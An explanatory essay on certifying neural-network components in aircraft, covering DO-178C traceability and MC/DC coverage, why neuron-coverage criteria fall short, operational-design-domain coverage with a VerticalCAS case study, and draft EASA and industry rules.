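# Certifying safety-critical machine learning components without human-readable explanations

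## How aircraft software is certified, and which steps a learned component cannot follow

In aircraft certification, a public authority, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), decides whether an aircraft design, including its software, is safe enough to fly. The manufacturer collects evidence at every stage of development, from the first list of hazards to the last test, and the authority judges whether that evidence is good enough. Nearly all of this evidence depends on someone being able to state what each piece of the software is for, which is possible because people wrote it.

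A learned component is a system part whose behaviour comes from training on data. Engineers choose a neural network's structure but not its individual numerical weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, separates components whose weights stay fixed in service from those that keep learning, and leaves the latter to future research. Even a component with fixed weights cannot supply some of the evidence that authorities normally expect.

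### From a hazard to a line of code

Engineers start with the whole aircraft, listing its functions and working out what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned. They assign each of these "failure conditions" to one of five classes. Every class except the lowest, which covers conditions with no effect on safety, has a ceiling on how often the condition may occur. The ceilings in this table come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on large airplanes. They are averages per flight hour, which the FAA treats as orders of magnitude. Each class corresponds to a design assurance level (DAL), which sets how rigorously developers must work. The last two columns give the software testing required at each level.

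| Failure condition | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | DAL | Tests of low-level requirements | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the airplane | 10⁻⁹ | A | Yes | Statement, decision, MC/DC |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | Yes | Statement, decision |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | Yes | Statement |
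| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin | 10⁻³ | D | No | None |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | No | None |

A catastrophic condition carries a further rule: no single failure may cause it, however unlikely that failure seems.

These ceilings suit hardware, which breaks at rates that engineers can measure. Software does not wear out. It fails because someone made a mistake in specifying or writing it, and the same circumstances will trigger the same failure every time. Safety assessments therefore put no number on software reliability, according to *AFE 87* (2020), the final report of an Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI) machine learning project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. Testing could not produce a number for the most critical functions either. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take at least about a billion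 hours of failure-free running, which is more than 100,000 years for a single unit.

Certification of aircraft software relies on development assurance, which the FAA defines as all the planned and systematic actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation. The agency accepts this for complex systems because testing them exhaustively is impossible or impractical. Software engineers therefore document how carefully they worked instead of giving a failure rate as hardware engineers do, and the development assurance level (DAL) determines how much care is required.

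Two families of industry standards supply the detail. One of them, ARP4754, covers the aircraft and its systems. Under it, engineers turn aircraft functions into system requirements, decide on backups and monitors, and assign a development assurance level (DAL) first to each function and then to each item of hardware or software that carries it out. The level depends on the use, whatever the technology. *ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) describes ADIMA, a system that uses neural networks to identify the device connected to a port from its electrical behaviour. ADIMA is assigned level D when it serves cabin lighting, but level A when it serves emergency lighting.

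DO-178C (ED-12C in Europe) applies from the software item down and has its own tiers of requirements. System requirements state the overall intent, high-level requirements combine that intent with the architecture, and low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write code from.

Suppose a high-level requirement is that the software must produce a signal whenever the aircraft is above 2,500 feet. The low-level requirements would specify which variable holds the altitude, how finely the software resolves it, whether exactly 2,500 feet triggers the signal, and what happens if the reading is missing. A programmer then writes a comparison and a few lines around it, and a tester derives test cases from the requirements. Documented links connect the requirements, code, and tests in both directions, a property engineers call traceability. A reviewer can follow the links down to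 confirm that every requirement has code and a test, and up to confirm that every piece of code has a requirement.

DO-178C gives little of the reasoning behind its objectives. A later study for the FAA reconstructed the implicit argument level by level and noted how much that argument relies on the system requirements and on a separate safety process. DO-178C evidence shows that software does what its requirements state, but others must show that the requirements are right.

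### What test coverage is for

Even when every requirement has a passing test, some of the code may never have run. Testers find such code by measuring structural coverage. They run the tests they derived from the requirements, and a tool records which parts of the code ran.

The allocation in the table's last two columns comes from *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), by four authors from NASA, the FAA, Boeing and Rockwell Collins. Statement coverage, required for levels A to C, means that tests have run every statement at least once. Decision coverage, required for A and B, means that every true-or-false decision has come out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), required only for level A, also means that each condition inside a decision has changed the outcome on its own. Level D requires none of the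 three, nor tests of low-level requirements. Luettig and colleagues likewise describe level D as needing assurance only at the high-level tier. The tutorial covers DO-178B, the previous edition, but DO-178C kept the same allocation.

The three conditions in the decision "(A or B) and C" have eight possible combinations of true and false, and testing four of them is enough to satisfy MC/DC.

| A | B | C | (A or B) and C | Chosen as |
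|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | False | False | |
| False | False | True | False | Test 1 |
| False | True | False | False | |
| False | True | True | True | Test 3 |
| True | False | False | False | Test 4 |
| True | False | True | True | Test 2 |
| True | True | False | False | |
| True | True | True | True | |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A and have different outcomes, which shows that A can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 2 and 4 show it for C. Tests 1 and 2 would be enough for decision coverage, but their outcomes would be the same if the decision were just "A".

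A decision with *n* conditions needs at least *n* + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to test every combination. The difference is small for three conditions but grows quickly with *n*. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logic in five level A avionics units that found two expressions with 36 or more conditions. With 36 conditions, MC/DC needs at least 37 tests, while testing every combination needs about 69 billion, which would take about 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

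A gap in coverage calls for investigation, and the tutorial lists four possible causes: the tests were too weak, a requirement was missing or inadequate, the code is dead (it serves no requirement and should be removed), or developers deliberately deactivated the code for this configuration. To close the gap, testers have to go back to the requirements. They may not write a test by reading the code, because they would then tend to treat whatever the code does as correct.

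One of the tutorial's examples shows the benefit of this. The requirement is "A and exactly one of B and C", but the programmer has typed B in place of the first A. All four of the accepted tests pass, but the coverage analysis shows that they have not fully exercised the logic. The tester then derives the missing case (A true, B false, C true) from the requirement, and the program gives the wrong answer.

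Tests can also achieve full coverage and still miss an error. If the programmer of the decision in the table had written "exactly one of A and B" instead of "A or B", the four tests would all pass and still achieve MC/DC, because none of them sets both A and B to true. Errors in numerical thresholds are even easier to miss. Hayhurst and colleagues give the example of an output that should switch on above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and 32,000 achieve MC/DC, and would still do so if the threshold were mistakenly set to 9,000. Good tests of the requirement, at 2,499, 2,500 and 2,501, would find that error.

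Coverage analysis helps engineers find code that their tests and requirements don't account for, which gives them grounds to believe that the program contains nothing unrequested. It does not prove the software correct, and it is somewhat imperfect even for its intended purpose. *Software Verification Tools Assessment Study* (Santhanam, Chilenski and colleagues, 2007) found continuing disagreement over the definitions of decision coverage and MC/DC, and its prototype test suite exposed anomalies in all three commercial coverage tools tested.

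### Where a learned component leaves the chain

Suppose the aircraft in the earlier example has no altimeter, and a neural network estimates altitude from a camera image. Engineers can still carry out the first steps: classifying the hazard, assigning a DAL and writing a requirement, for example that the estimate must be within 20 feet of the true altitude.

At the next step down in ordinary development, as the FAA describes it, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above it and justifies it with a rational explanation and a documented link to that higher requirement. The designer can do neither when training produces the component. In the agency's words, "The lower-level requirements are the learned AI implementation". The 20-foot requirement, for example, may be implemented by fifty thousand weights, and an engineer could say only that each weight serves the whole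 requirement in combination with all the others.

The program that multiplies a network's inputs by its weights and adds up the results is ordinary software, and the FAA expects ordinary methods to work on it, with some adaptation. Those methods trace the program only as far as the definition of the network, so they can establish that the aircraft computes exactly the function that training produced. But the trace links that would normally show whether this is the right function are missing.

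Code coverage has the same problem. A typical network layer multiplies, adds, and replaces negative results with zero, which can be coded as a loop containing one comparison. A single image will usually produce both positive and negative sums, and so exercise every statement and both outcomes of the comparison. A network a hundred times larger could use the same loop, and a badly trained network would achieve the same coverage as a good one. Coverage can help to find unrequested behaviour in hand-written software because such behaviour generally needs extra code. In a network, unwanted behaviour needs no extra code because it arises from the same weights as the wanted behaviour. Researchers have proposed measures that count neurons instead of statements, but Luettig and colleagues report that these do not cover behaviour in the same way.

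Sources differ on what fills the empty tier. The FAA puts the weights there. Luettig and colleagues put the training data there, and AVSI similarly describes datasets as the replacement for traditional requirements. The choice matters in practice because people can review data by checking labels, counting the night-time images, and comparing the collection with a stated range of operating conditions.

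AVSI's project members were wary of relying on reviews of the training data. A training set may be incomplete, and nothing guarantees that it represents the inputs the component will receive. For perception tasks, it may be impossible to write a full specification to check the data against; they ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Image changes too small for a human reviewer to notice can also alter a network's output. Data review still seems worth doing, but it doesn't establish how the trained component will behave.

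Problems with certifying a learned item also weaken the safety case for the system that contains it. Aircraft often run copies of one program on several computers, which protects against a computer failing but assumes that the program itself is sound. AVSI points out that this assumption weakens once confidence in the program falls. Engineers also analyse how each part might fail and with what effect, but the FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a learned component may not be "identifiable". Luettig and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to make two networks different enough to count as independent backups for each other. The networks might need to differ in their data, structure, training settings or all of these.

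The missing links obstruct certification mainly from level C upward, because at level D the standard does not require the tier that a network lacks. The FAA therefore wants manufacturers to begin with functions whose failure would be minor, and for now it sets the criteria project by project. This is a sensible way to gain experience, but it will not by itself produce an argument for level A.

### Numbers that coverage never reached

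Certified software often contains large blocks of numbers that coverage criteria do not address, such as data tables. The criteria in DO-178B follow the flow of control through a program and, as Hayhurst and colleagues note, include no explicit criterion for the flow of data. If a program stores a thousand correction factors as constants in a table, tests can achieve full MC/DC of the lookup routine while reading only a few of them.

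Engineers check the entries by other means, usually by comparing them with the measurements or calculations they came from. This works because each entry has a meaning of its own, such as the correction for one speed at one height. If an entry is wrong, engineers can replace it with the correct value.

Using machine learning does not by itself prevent certification. AVSI sees little safety concern when machine learning tunes the feedback settings of a flight control system during development and engineers then fix those settings. They can verify the controller by its stability margins and its response to a disturbance, as they would if a person had chosen the settings.

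A network has too many weights for the classical analysis of a controller, and the weights cannot be checked one by one like the entries in a table, because no single weight has a correct value. Only the function that they compute together can be right or wrong. Certifying the component therefore requires examining that function as a whole, over a range of inputs vastly larger than any table covers.

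### Three senses of "explanation"

Engineers and regulators often respond to this by asking for a learned component that people can understand or explain. The request can mean at least three things.

One kind of explanation is the designer's account of why each part of the product exists. Traceability records this account. The FAA writes that conventional methods assume "a designer can explain every aspect of the system design". The account is for the certifying engineer, and it covers the component's behaviour in general, before any flight takes place.

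Another kind of explanation gives an operator information about a particular output, such as a warning accompanied by a camera image with the relevant patch highlighted. AVSI envisions such aids in the cockpit during abnormal situations. They may well help a pilot decide what to do next, but they are poor evidence that the component is sound. AVSI cites a study in which people followed a robot guide to an emergency exit. The robot's navigation errors lowered their trust, and a well-timed explanation or apology restored it, although an apology carries no information about whether the next direction will be correct. The FAA makes a more modest demand, that pilots understand the modes, normal operation and malfunctions of their automation. A good manual and training can provide that understanding without explaining individual outputs.

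The remaining sense is an account of what the network's activations represent and how they combine to produce an output, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. A successful account might reveal that a network gives right answers for a bad reason. AVSI illustrates the danger with a story about a military classifier that was supposed to separate friendly tanks from enemy ones but had learned to separate sunny photographs from overcast ones. The essay AVSI cites for the story calls it an urban legend, though this type of failure is plausible. As of 2020, AVSI judged the available methods to be mostly heuristic. A developer could use them to test a hunch about a model but not to extract firm rules.

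Explaining a component in one sense does not explain it in the others. A pilot can have a clear display for every output of a network whose inner workings nobody understands. Researchers might work out a network's mechanism in detail and still have no requirement that calls for it. DO-178C evidence supplies the designer's account, so a learned component has to provide that account or do without it.

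### Splitting a system and splitting a network

Traceability works because people can divide software into parts and give each part a requirement that they can check separately. This property, called decomposability, applies at two scales, which people tend to conflate when they discuss neural networks.

Engineers can usually divide a system that contains a neural network easily. ADIMA, the device-identification system that Luettig and colleagues built, has one network that flags unfamiliar electrical readings and another that classifies the readings that pass. An engineer can state each network's job in a sentence. The classifier itself is harder to divide. It has layers and neurons, but no engineer gave the neurons separate jobs, so there are no separate requirements to check them against.

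For the first kind of division, engineers can use contracts, which state what each component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Modular verification means checking each component against its contract and then deriving a property of the system from the contracts alone.

In the altitude signal example, *h* is the true altitude and *e* is the network's estimate, both in feet. The network's contract assumes that the camera image comes from a stated range of weather, light and terrain, and guarantees that *e* is within 20 feet of *h*. The second component compares *e* with 2,480 and guarantees a signal whenever *e* is higher. When the aircraft is above 2,500 feet, *e* is above 2,480 because the estimate is at most 20 feet too low, so the signal comes on and the system meets its requirement. Some signals will come early, because an estimate that is 20 feet too high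 can trigger the comparison when the aircraft has only just passed 2,460 feet.

That derivation does not refer to weights, neurons or training images, so if the network meets its contract, the argument does not depend on how the network works internally. The contract can also serve part of the purpose of structural coverage. A proof that the network meets the 20-foot guarantee for every input the assumption allows would rule out unintended estimates outside that band for those inputs, whatever the weights contained.

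The difficulty now lies in the contract, which can fall short in several ways. Engineers may be able to test the guarantee only on a sample of images, and must then infer whether it holds for the rest. The aircraft may fly into conditions that the assumption excludes, where the guarantee does not apply, so something has to detect when this happens. Or the contract may omit a property that matters. For example, an error of 20 feet might be harmless when it varies at random but dangerous when it persists in one direction throughout a descent. In conventional development, people who understand the parts have some chance of noticing such an omission as they write and review them, but with a network that chance is smaller or absent.

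A draft industry standard groups a trained model with its supporting software and hardware into a single unit, the ML constituent. The question for certification is whether verifying this unit as one module against a stated contract can replace an understandable explanation of how it works, and if so, up to which design assurance level.

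## Measuring test coverage of a neural network

Structural coverage tells engineers which parts of a program their tests have run. For a neural network this information is easy to get and not worth much, as an example small enough to work out by hand makes clear. The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two layers of three neurons each. Its weights come from an illustration by Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*. The neurons in the first layer compute these sums:

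- a₁ = 4x₁ + x₂
- a₂ = −2x₂
- a₃ = x₂ − x₁

Each neuron passes on its sum if it is positive and passes on zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The second layer applies the same rule to sums of the first layer's outputs:

- b₁ = 2a₁ − 7a₂ + a₃
- b₂ = 3a₁ + 6a₂ − 5a₃
- b₃ = −a₁ + 4a₂ + 9a₃

A few lines of code, run once per layer, are enough for the whole network:

```
for each neuron j in the layer:
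    sum = bias[j]
    for each input h:
        sum = sum + weight[h][j] * input[h]
    if sum > 0:
        output[j] = sum
    else:
        output[j] = 0
```

Suppose a tester enters (0, 1). The first layer's sums are 1, −2 and 1, so the comparison is true for a₁ and a₃ and false for a₂. This one test runs every statement and produces both outcomes of every decision. Because each decision contains only one condition, the test also satisfies MC/DC, the criterion for level A software. Any other input to this network except (0, 0) would also achieve 100% coverage.

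*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) also notes that a single test case can give 100% coverage of a network used in aircraft, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. "Exercises" means that the program computes the neuron's sum, as it did for a₂, even if the output is zero. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect on fifteen networks, including image classifiers, steering systems for cars and malware detectors. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in all fifteen, and one input was enough for most of them.

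Coverage is still useful for checking the inference code, the ordinary program that runs the trained network. If a programmer's inner loop stopped after the first input, the test (0, 1) would produce sums of 0, 0 and 0, and the tester would notice the error by calculating the correct sums from the weights. If the program also contained a branch for a missing sensor reading, the coverage report would show that no test had run it. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) concludes that a developer can meet DO-178C's structural coverage objectives for a network, but that the result is not representative because the weights determine the network's behaviour.

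### Counting neurons instead of statements

Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage as a replacement. They compared a neuron to a program statement, since each transforms the results of earlier steps and passes them on. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test. For a set of tests *T* and a set of neurons *N*:

NC(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for some *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|

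(The formula printed in the paper has "for all" tests, but its text and results use "at least one".)

The next table gives the sums in the small network for three inputs, before ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero.

| Input | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 8 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | 2 | −1 | −14 | 12 | 8 |
| (0.1, −0.01) | 0.39 | 0.02 | −0.11 | 0.64 | 1.29 | −0.31 |

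With a threshold of zero, the first input activates four of the six neurons, so neuron coverage is 67%. The second input activates the other two and brings coverage to 100%.

Larger networks can give much lower figures, depending on the threshold. Pei and colleagues rescaled the outputs to between 0 and 1 where necessary and set the threshold at 0.75. Ten random inputs then covered between 0.3% and 33.1% of the neurons, and the lowest figure was for an image classifier with about 94,000 neurons. But Sun and colleagues point out that a few inputs from the training data can give 100% neuron coverage, so a developer could meet the criterion with very little testing.

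*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed finer measures. The method first runs the training data through the network and records each neuron's lowest and highest outputs.

| Measure | What the tests must reach | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| *k*-multisection coverage | Each of *k* equal sections of a neuron's recorded range | Sections reached / (*k* × \|*N*\|) |
| Boundary coverage | Outputs below and above the recorded range | Outer regions reached / (2 × \|*N*\|) |
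| Strong activation coverage | Outputs above the recorded range | Upper regions reached / \|*N*\| |
| Top-*k* coverage | A place among the *k* most active neurons in the layer | Neurons that achieved it / \|*N*\| |

These measures are harder to satisfy, and their scores are harder to interpret. On LeNet-5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, the 10,000 standard test images reached 68.5% of the sections when Ma and colleagues divided each neuron's output range into 1,000, and 37.2% when they divided it into 10,000. The second figure could not have been very high, because even if a neuron's outputs fell evenly at random over its range, 10,000 images would be expected to reach only about 63% of 10,000 sections.

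Ma and colleagues then added 10,000 adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly so that the network gets them wrong. Coverage of the 10,000 sections rose from 37.2% to as much as 48.8%. They take such increases as a sign that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. However, the enlarged set contained twice as many images, which may explain some of the increase.

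### A version of MC/DC for neurons

Sun and colleagues came closest to the criterion that aviation uses. In MC/DC, each condition has to change the outcome of a decision on its own. They treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Their main criterion, sign-sign coverage, considers every pair of neurons in adjacent layers. Two tests cover the pair (aᵢ, bⱼ) if:

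- aᵢ switches between active and inactive;
- every other neuron in the same layer as aᵢ stays as it was;
- bⱼ also switches.

The score is the number of covered pairs divided by the number of all pairs. The small network has nine pairs between its two layers. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1), which gave 100% neuron coverage, cover none of them, because all three first-layer neurons switch at once and we can't tell which one affected the second layer. Between (0, −1) and the third input in the table, (0.1, −0.01), only a₁ switches in the first layer, while b₁ and b₃ switch in the second. This covers the pairs (a₁, b₁) and (a₁, b₃), so the score for all three tests is 2/9, or 22%. Further tests can cover the remaining seven pairs.

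A neuron's output can also change a great deal without the neuron switching on or off. Sun and colleagues therefore added three variants in which a large change in value replaces the switch in the earlier neuron, the later one or both. The developer has to decide what counts as a large change. In their experiments, the later neuron's value had to at least double for one variant and increase fivefold for another, and they admit that these choices were experimental.

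They tried the criteria on ten networks that classify handwritten digits with at least 97% accuracy. Their test generator achieved between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples. They take this as evidence that the criterion helps find bugs. But they also designed the generator to make the two inputs in each pair as similar as possible. An adversarial example is an input that differs slightly from another but receives a different label, so the search might have found many of them without a coverage target.

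### Whether higher scores mean better tests

Researchers soon began to doubt that coverage was responsible for finding the errors. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) reported from a preliminary exploration that adversarial examples occur throughout the finely divided space that such criteria define, while natural inputs are very sparse in it. If this is right, a tool that searches for small harmful changes to inputs will find some almost wherever it starts, and a high coverage score at the end explains little of its success.

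Harel-Canada and colleagues generated test suites with higher neuron coverage to test whether higher coverage makes a suite better (*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, 2020). Higher coverage led to fewer detected defects, inputs that were less natural, and outputs biased towards particular classes.

An early sign of this appeared in the DeepXplore results. Pei and colleagues ran their generator on 2,000 digit images with and without neuron coverage as a goal, three times each. The goal raised coverage by just over one percentage point each time and reduced the number of inputs on which the tested networks disagreed, for example from 871 to 776. They considered this an improvement because the inputs were more diverse, but they measured diversity as the average distance between a generated image and its original, which also grows when images become less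 realistic.

The MC/DC-style criterion did no better in a small experiment in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020). The experiment used 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for one image classifier and compared each set's sign-sign coverage with its share of adversarial examples. The rank correlation was −0.54, so sets with more adversarial examples tended to have lower coverage. The experiment included only one network because the criterion takes so much computation.

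Newer measures have problems too. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines a criterion called NLC, which other researchers introduced in 2023. NLC avoids thresholds by measuring how widely neuron outputs vary and how they vary together. For a single neuron, it is the variance. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a score of 100, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the original tests are still included. NLC's inventors proposed updating the score only when it rises, but then it depends on the order of the tests. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so developers cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

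Some researchers still defend measuring coverage in neural networks. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning Model in Image Recognition via Coverage Test* (2025) repeats the original analogy: running more of a program's statements makes testers more likely to find a fault, so tests of a network should activate more of its neurons. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that MC/DC-style criteria are the most likely to enter certification procedures for safety-critical systems.

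Kim and colleagues offer a better defence, which is that coverage and fault-finding are different things. In ordinary software, one test that triggers a bug covers less code than a broad suite that triggers none. Likewise, a test set made up entirely of adversarial examples might find many faults but neglect the normal inputs that a component mostly handles. This is a fair objection to the −0.54 correlation, which shows that sign-sign coverage is a bad predictor of how many adversarial examples a test set contains but does not rule out other uses for coverage. To be useful for certification, coverage would have to do what it does for aircraft software, which is to expose behaviour not specified in any requirement, as well as weaknesses in the tests and requirements.

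### Why a neuron is not like a branch

When no test has run a branch in ordinary code, the tester can read the branch and follow its trace link to see whether any requirement calls for it. If no test has activated neuron a₂ in the small network, an engineer can still see that it activates whenever x₂ is negative, because there are only two inputs. In a network with thousands of neurons and a camera image as input, there may be no such description of when a neuron activates. An unactivated neuron might respond to a rare but important condition, duplicate what other neurons do, or do nothing useful. It has no requirement of its own, so the engineer cannot look up which of these is true. Deleting it would therefore be reckless, but keeping it provides no assurance.

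Closing the gap is also difficult because there is no requirement from which to derive the missing test. In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues instead pick an inactive neuron and use the network's gradients (how each output changes as the input changes) to adjust an image until the neuron switches on. This doesn't establish the correct answer for the new image, so they compare several networks trained for the same task and look for disagreements. Sun and colleagues instead assume that two sufficiently similar inputs should have the same label. Both are sensible ways to look for errors, but several networks can agree on the same wrong answer, and two similar images sometimes should have different labels, such as when the aircraft is just above a threshold in one and just below it in the other.

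The analogy has some basis. In LeNet-5, which has 268 neurons, Pei and colleagues found that two images of the same digit activated an average of 74.2 neurons in common, compared with 45.9 for images of different digits. Activations therefore carry some information about the kind of input, and a neuron that stays inactive through thousands of tests may indicate that the tests are missing a kind of input. Pei and colleagues go further and argue that each neuron tends to learn its own set of rules, but acknowledge that a neuron does not always correspond to a particular object or property.

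Mechanistic interpretability could strengthen the analogy if it gave engineers reliable descriptions of what each part of a network responds to, though such a description would still not be a requirement. Sun and colleagues defined their criteria over "features", which can be groups of neurons, so the criteria could accommodate these descriptions, but their tests on the ten digit-recognition networks used single neurons.

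### Covering the operating conditions

Another approach is to measure how well the tests cover the network's inputs, without examining its internals. Engineers can state what the inputs should be because they define the operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which the component is meant to work. They divide each parameter of the domain into intervals, called bins, and each combination of one bin per parameter forms a cell. The tests cover a cell if at least one of them falls inside it.

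EASA's guidance asks for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" and suggests dividing the parameter space this way. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has told industry it expects evidence of "data completeness", meaning that the data used to build the model span all valid input values.

The obstacle is the number of cells, which is *b*ᵈ for *d* parameters with *b* bins each. The next table assumes ten bins per parameter, one test per cell, and a hundred tests a second.

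| Parameters | Cells | Time to test each cell once |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 1 million | 2.8 hours |
| 10 | 10 billion | 3.2 years |
| 15 | 10¹⁵ | About 317,000 years |

For camera images, engineers divide up the conditions in which the camera takes the picture, such as visibility, the height of the sun and the type of terrain. Using the pixels as parameters would produce too many cells to test, because even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the digit images, has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions when each pixel can take 256 values. Dividing up the conditions keeps the number of cells manageable, but each cell contains an enormous variety of images.

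*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026) proposes a method for reducing the number of cells before testing. Engineers first combine related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and exclude combinations that are physically impossible or irrelevant to safety. Where a dependence is only statistical, they may also exclude very unlikely combinations if the authority agrees. They choose narrower bins for parameters that matter more to safety, compare the cells with the existing tests, and write new tests until every remaining cell contains one.

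Their case study is VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five parameters:

| Parameter | Range | Bins at first | Bins after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | ±1,500 feet | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | ±3,200 feet per minute | 32 | 1 |
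| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | Nine possibilities | 9 | 1 |

The first set of bins gives 55,296,000 cells, and the second gives 192,000. Stefani and colleagues then calculate the largest altitude difference that the aircraft could close in the time available. The other aircraft flies level in their scenarios, so the gap can shrink by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. They count anything within 100 feet as a near collision, so an aircraft ten seconds away matters only if it is within about 633 feet vertically. They remove the cells beyond this limit and those in which the two aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which leaves 76,416 cells.

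The existing data consisted of 1.97 million rows from earlier simulations, but these covered only 2,001 of the remaining cells, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, so the low figure is no criticism of them, but it shows that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its spread. The method also produced a list of the 74,415 empty cells, which engineers can turn directly into new scenarios.

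Stefani and colleagues say that the final reduction, of about 60%, preserves every safety-relevant combination, but this holds only under the study's assumptions. Most of the overall reduction came earlier, when they gave two parameters a single bin each, which eliminated 99.7% of the cells. One of those parameters was the other aircraft's vertical speed. If that aircraft can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at ten seconds rises from about 633 feet to about 1,167. An aircraft 1,000 feet above would then be a possible threat, although the case study excludes it. Stefani and colleagues note that the calculation can allow for this by adding the two speeds, but the number of cells would rise again.

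A test set that excludes harmless situations is also unlikely to expose unwanted advice in those situations. For example, the study removes the cell in which an aircraft is below another and descending safely away from it, because the two are moving apart. A faulty network could still advise a climb there and create the danger it was supposed to prevent.

### Which purposes input coverage serves

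According to Dmitriev and colleagues, DO-178C calls for two kinds of coverage analysis. Engineers check that the tests cover the requirements, and then that those tests cover the structure of the code. Dividing the operating conditions into cells extends the requirements check. It is good at finding weak tests. The list of empty cells in VerticalCAS is more useful than a list of inactive neurons because an engineer can recreate and judge the situation each cell describes.

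Measuring coverage can also reveal missing requirements, though less reliably. An engineer who has to write a test for an empty cell must decide what the component should do there, and may find that the requirements don't specify it. This works only for parameters that are already in the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) describes a domain as complete only if no safety-relevant attribute is missing from it. Counting cells cannot establish this. If glare from wet tarmac confuses a camera and the domain has no parameter for wet surfaces, the tests could cover every cell without including a wet runway.

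The main reason for measuring structural coverage is to find unintended behaviour, and this is where input coverage is weakest. Stefani and colleagues say that covering a cell shows only that a test took place there. They consider it necessary for safety but not sufficient. Testers of ordinary software know from the requirements where the thresholds are, and can test on either side of them. A network's output may change abruptly at undocumented points determined by training, and there is no reason for these to coincide with the edges of the cells. A VerticalCAS cell is 30 feet high, 200 feet per minute wide and one second long, and a correct answer at one point in it does not guarantee correct answers at the others.

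Narrower bins reduce this uncertainty, but halving the width of every bin doubles the number of cells for each parameter, so ten parameters would need 1,024 times as many cells. Stefani and colleagues suggest combining input coverage with measures of the network's internal representation, since the network may represent two inputs from distant cells almost identically and two from the same cell very differently. That could help engineers choose additional tests within a cell, but it would not establish how the network behaves between those tests.

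In a contract that pairs assumptions with guarantees, the operational design domain is the assumption, and input coverage measures how thoroughly engineers have sampled it. To claim that the guarantee also holds for untested inputs, they need a proof, a statistical argument with a stated margin of error, or a runtime monitor that catches violations.

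## The draft European rules and the joint industry standard

European regulators and an international industry committee are each writing rules for learned components. Both have had to decide what engineers should provide in place of traceability and structural coverage. Their answers are similar, partly because regulators take part in the committee's work.

Issue 02 of EASA's series of concept papers, from March 2024, sets numbered objectives for systems that assist people (Level 1) or share tasks with them under human oversight (Level 2). These levels describe a system's authority and are separate from DALs. A concept paper is not law, but EASA can make one binding on a particular project. It did so with *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition that requires applicants to meet each applicable objective of the first concept paper. EASA explained that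 its existing specifications for small aircraft did not adequately cover explainability or ethics.

General rules are following slowly. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 responds to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) gave 2026 as its expected date. The joint industry standard is also a draft, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and SAE International, which issue many of the standards that aviation authorities accept, will publish it.

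| Document | First published | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 02 | March 2024 | Final |
| NPA 2025-07 | 10 November 2025 | Comments closed in March 2026; EASA had still to respond in September |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | 3 June 2026 | Consultation closed on 12 August 2026 |
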